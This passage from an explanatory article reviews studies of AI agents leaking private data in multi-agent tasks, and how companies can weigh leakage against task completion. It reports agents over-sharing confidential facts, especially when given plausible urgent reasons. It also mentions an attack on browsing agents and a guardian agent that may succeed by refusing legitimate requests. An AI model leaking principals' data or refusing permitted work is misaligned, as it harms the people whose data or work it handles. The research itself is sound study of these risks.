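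The second defence adds a guardian agent that checks each planned disclosure and can allow, reduce or refuse it, or require verification. It cut over-exposure at high trust by about as much as splitting secrets did. At low trust, it increased over-exposure for Llama, though by less than splitting secrets did, and caused no increase for DeepSeek. The guardian's published instructions are mostly general advice against fraud, such as verifying identities and distrusting urgent requests, so a guardian with rules written for the data it protects might do better.

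The researchers recommend using both defences together but tested each separately. They claim that the defences don't materially reduce task success but give no figures, so the guardian could have achieved its result by refusing legitimate requests.

One result is useful in practice despite these problems. Agents exposed too much data in 41% of emergencies and other unexpected requests, but in only 20% of cases where someone impersonated a superior. Like the agents in AE Studio's experiment and *PiSAs*, they seem to have been better at refusing obvious tricks than requests that came with a plausible reason to share.

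### Inherent cost or lack of skill?

Some loss of cooperation is unavoidable. If a job requires Eva's exact pay and Payroll has promised not to reveal it, even a perfect agent must break the promise or leave the job unfinished. Other jobs could be finished with a reply that protects the data, but the agent fails to find such a reply. Better models can reduce only the second kind of loss.

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured something close to the first kind in 50 scenarios designed to test this trade-off. When agents could share no sensitive data, task success dropped to between 35% and 65%. We can infer little from this about how much task success would drop if agents shared only the minimum necessary information, which the researchers recommend instead.

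*PAC-BENCH* was meant to contain only jobs that agents can complete within the rules. A language model removed the infeasible ones, so most of the remaining losses should come from lack of skill. But the benchmark has two kinds of rule, and only one was generated with a safeguard against making jobs infeasible. "Range" rules forbid revealing a particular part of the data, such as one department's pay, and the instructions for generating them say not to restrict anything the job needs. The instructions for "change" rules, which forbid repeating original values such as exact salaries, don't include this requirement.

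Agents broke change rules more often, whichever model started. GPT-5.1's privacy score was 0.35 under change rules and 0.65 under range rules, but its task scores were almost equal (0.89 and 0.91). These privacy scores apparently use a different scale from the main results. Of the 41 conversations with invented details, 30 involved change rules. One possible explanation is that some jobs need the original values, so agents have to leak or invent them to finish. Another is that transforming a value is harder than leaving it out. Unless someone shows a valid solution to every job, *PAC-BENCH* can't establish how much of the measured loss in cooperation is unavoidable.

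The evidence from *PiSAs* is stronger because every task has a solution that reveals nothing inappropriate, so any loss must come from the agents or the way the system connects them. Among the eight models tested with direct contact, those that leaked less generally completed more tasks. Kimi K2.5 leaked 47.5% of the inappropriate facts and completed 39% of tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 leaked 11.4% and completed 71%. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, leaking 11.9% but completing only 42%. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), agents running on Gemini, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 often leaked much more than those running on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-6, despite completing similar shares of ordinary tasks.

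Training can also reduce leakage without making agents less useful. In *Loyal Agents*, a second model reads each reply and tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts. The agent then receives the reward

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage.

An agent that refuses everything gets little reward, because its replies score zero for usefulness. Training on this reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's leakage from 37.0% to 5.6% and raised its usefulness from 58.1% to 62.8%. Two other small models also improved on both measures. At most 3.1% of the checked replies contained misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training, so the agents apparently didn't learn to invent details. But the tasks were designed so that the private facts were unnecessary, so the results apply only to the avoidable loss of cooperation.

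Other training has reduced task performance. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) trained chains of agents with a penalty for leakage, measured by how much information passed along the chain. Leakage fell sharply, but scores on ordinary tasks dropped by 5 to 9 points. Even a well-chosen penalty may therefore cause some loss of performance, particularly when several agents have to pass information on.

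Attacks can also create a trade-off between privacy and task completion that is otherwise avoidable. *GapLeak* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, found that agents that did better at ordinary tasks also tended to protect privacy better, since doing a task properly usually meant staying within what the user had authorised. Under the study's attack, more than half of the model averages with task success above 50% had a privacy score of zero. Instructions that restricted what agents could read or submit reduced disclosure but lowered task completion.

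These results suggest that lack of skill causes much of the loss in cooperative tasks, where models of similar ability differ widely and training can improve both measures. The evidence is weaker for tasks under attack and for tasks that need the protected data itself.

### Choosing an operating point

Until agents are perfect, a company that uses them has to decide how much leakage to accept for how much completed work. It can start by running the same jobs with different models, privacy instructions or guard thresholds, then plotting each setup with leakage on the horizontal axis and completed tasks on the vertical axis. Setups nearer the top left leak less and complete more tasks. The setup the company chooses is its operating point.

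The first step is to discard every version that another one beats on both leakage and task completion. In Gupta and colleagues' results, GPT-6 Astra with direct contact leaks slightly more than Claude Fable 5.1 and completes far fewer tasks, so a company that cares only about these two measures should not choose it.

The remaining versions involve a real choice. One way to make it is to decide how many points of task completion one point of leakage is worth, call that number λ, and choose the version with the highest value of

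score = tasks completed − λ × facts leaked.

The reward in *Loyal Agents* has the same form, with λ = 0.5. The table applies the formula to *PiSAs*. Leakage here is the share of inappropriate facts that agents used or passed on in at least one of three runs.

| System | Facts leaked | Tasks completed | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single agent | 40.3% | 83.3% | 63.2 | 43.0 | −158.5 |
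| GPT-6 Astra, single agent | 19.3% | 76.3% | 66.7 | 57.0 | −39.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, direct contact | 11.4% | 71.1% | 65.4 | 59.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct contact | 9.2% | 59.3% | 54.7 | 50.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct contact | 11.9% | 41.9% | 36.0 | 30.0 | −29.5 |

Claude Fable 5.1 with direct contact has the best score when λ is between about 0.7 and 5.4, so a company can choose this system without knowing λ precisely. If λ is above about 6.4, every system scores below zero, and the company would do better to use none of them for these tasks.

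If a promise or a law forbids one shared agent from holding everybody's data, the systems in the first two rows are ruled out, however many tasks they complete.

The leak rates for Fable and Sol with direct contact differ by 2.2 points, and each has a standard error of about 1 point, so Sol may not leak less than Fable. A company very concerned about leakage should run more tests before giving up 12 points of task completion for that difference.

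*AgentCIScope* found that rerunning the same tasks exposed leaks that the first run had missed. If a weekly job has an independent 9% chance of leaking something each time, the chance of at least one leak in 12 weeks is 1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 68%. The company should therefore measure leakage over the period it will use the agents.

A plot of job completion against leaks should also show each pair's joint score, which is the share of jobs completed without a leak. In *PAC-BENCH*, two Qwen agents completed 42% of jobs and leaked in 32% of conversations. A pair in which Claude started and Llama was its partner completed 35% and leaked in 30%. The Claude and Llama pair completed 26% of jobs without a leak, compared with only 15% for the Qwen pair, even though the Qwen pair looks like the better choice for most purposes when the plot omits the joint score.
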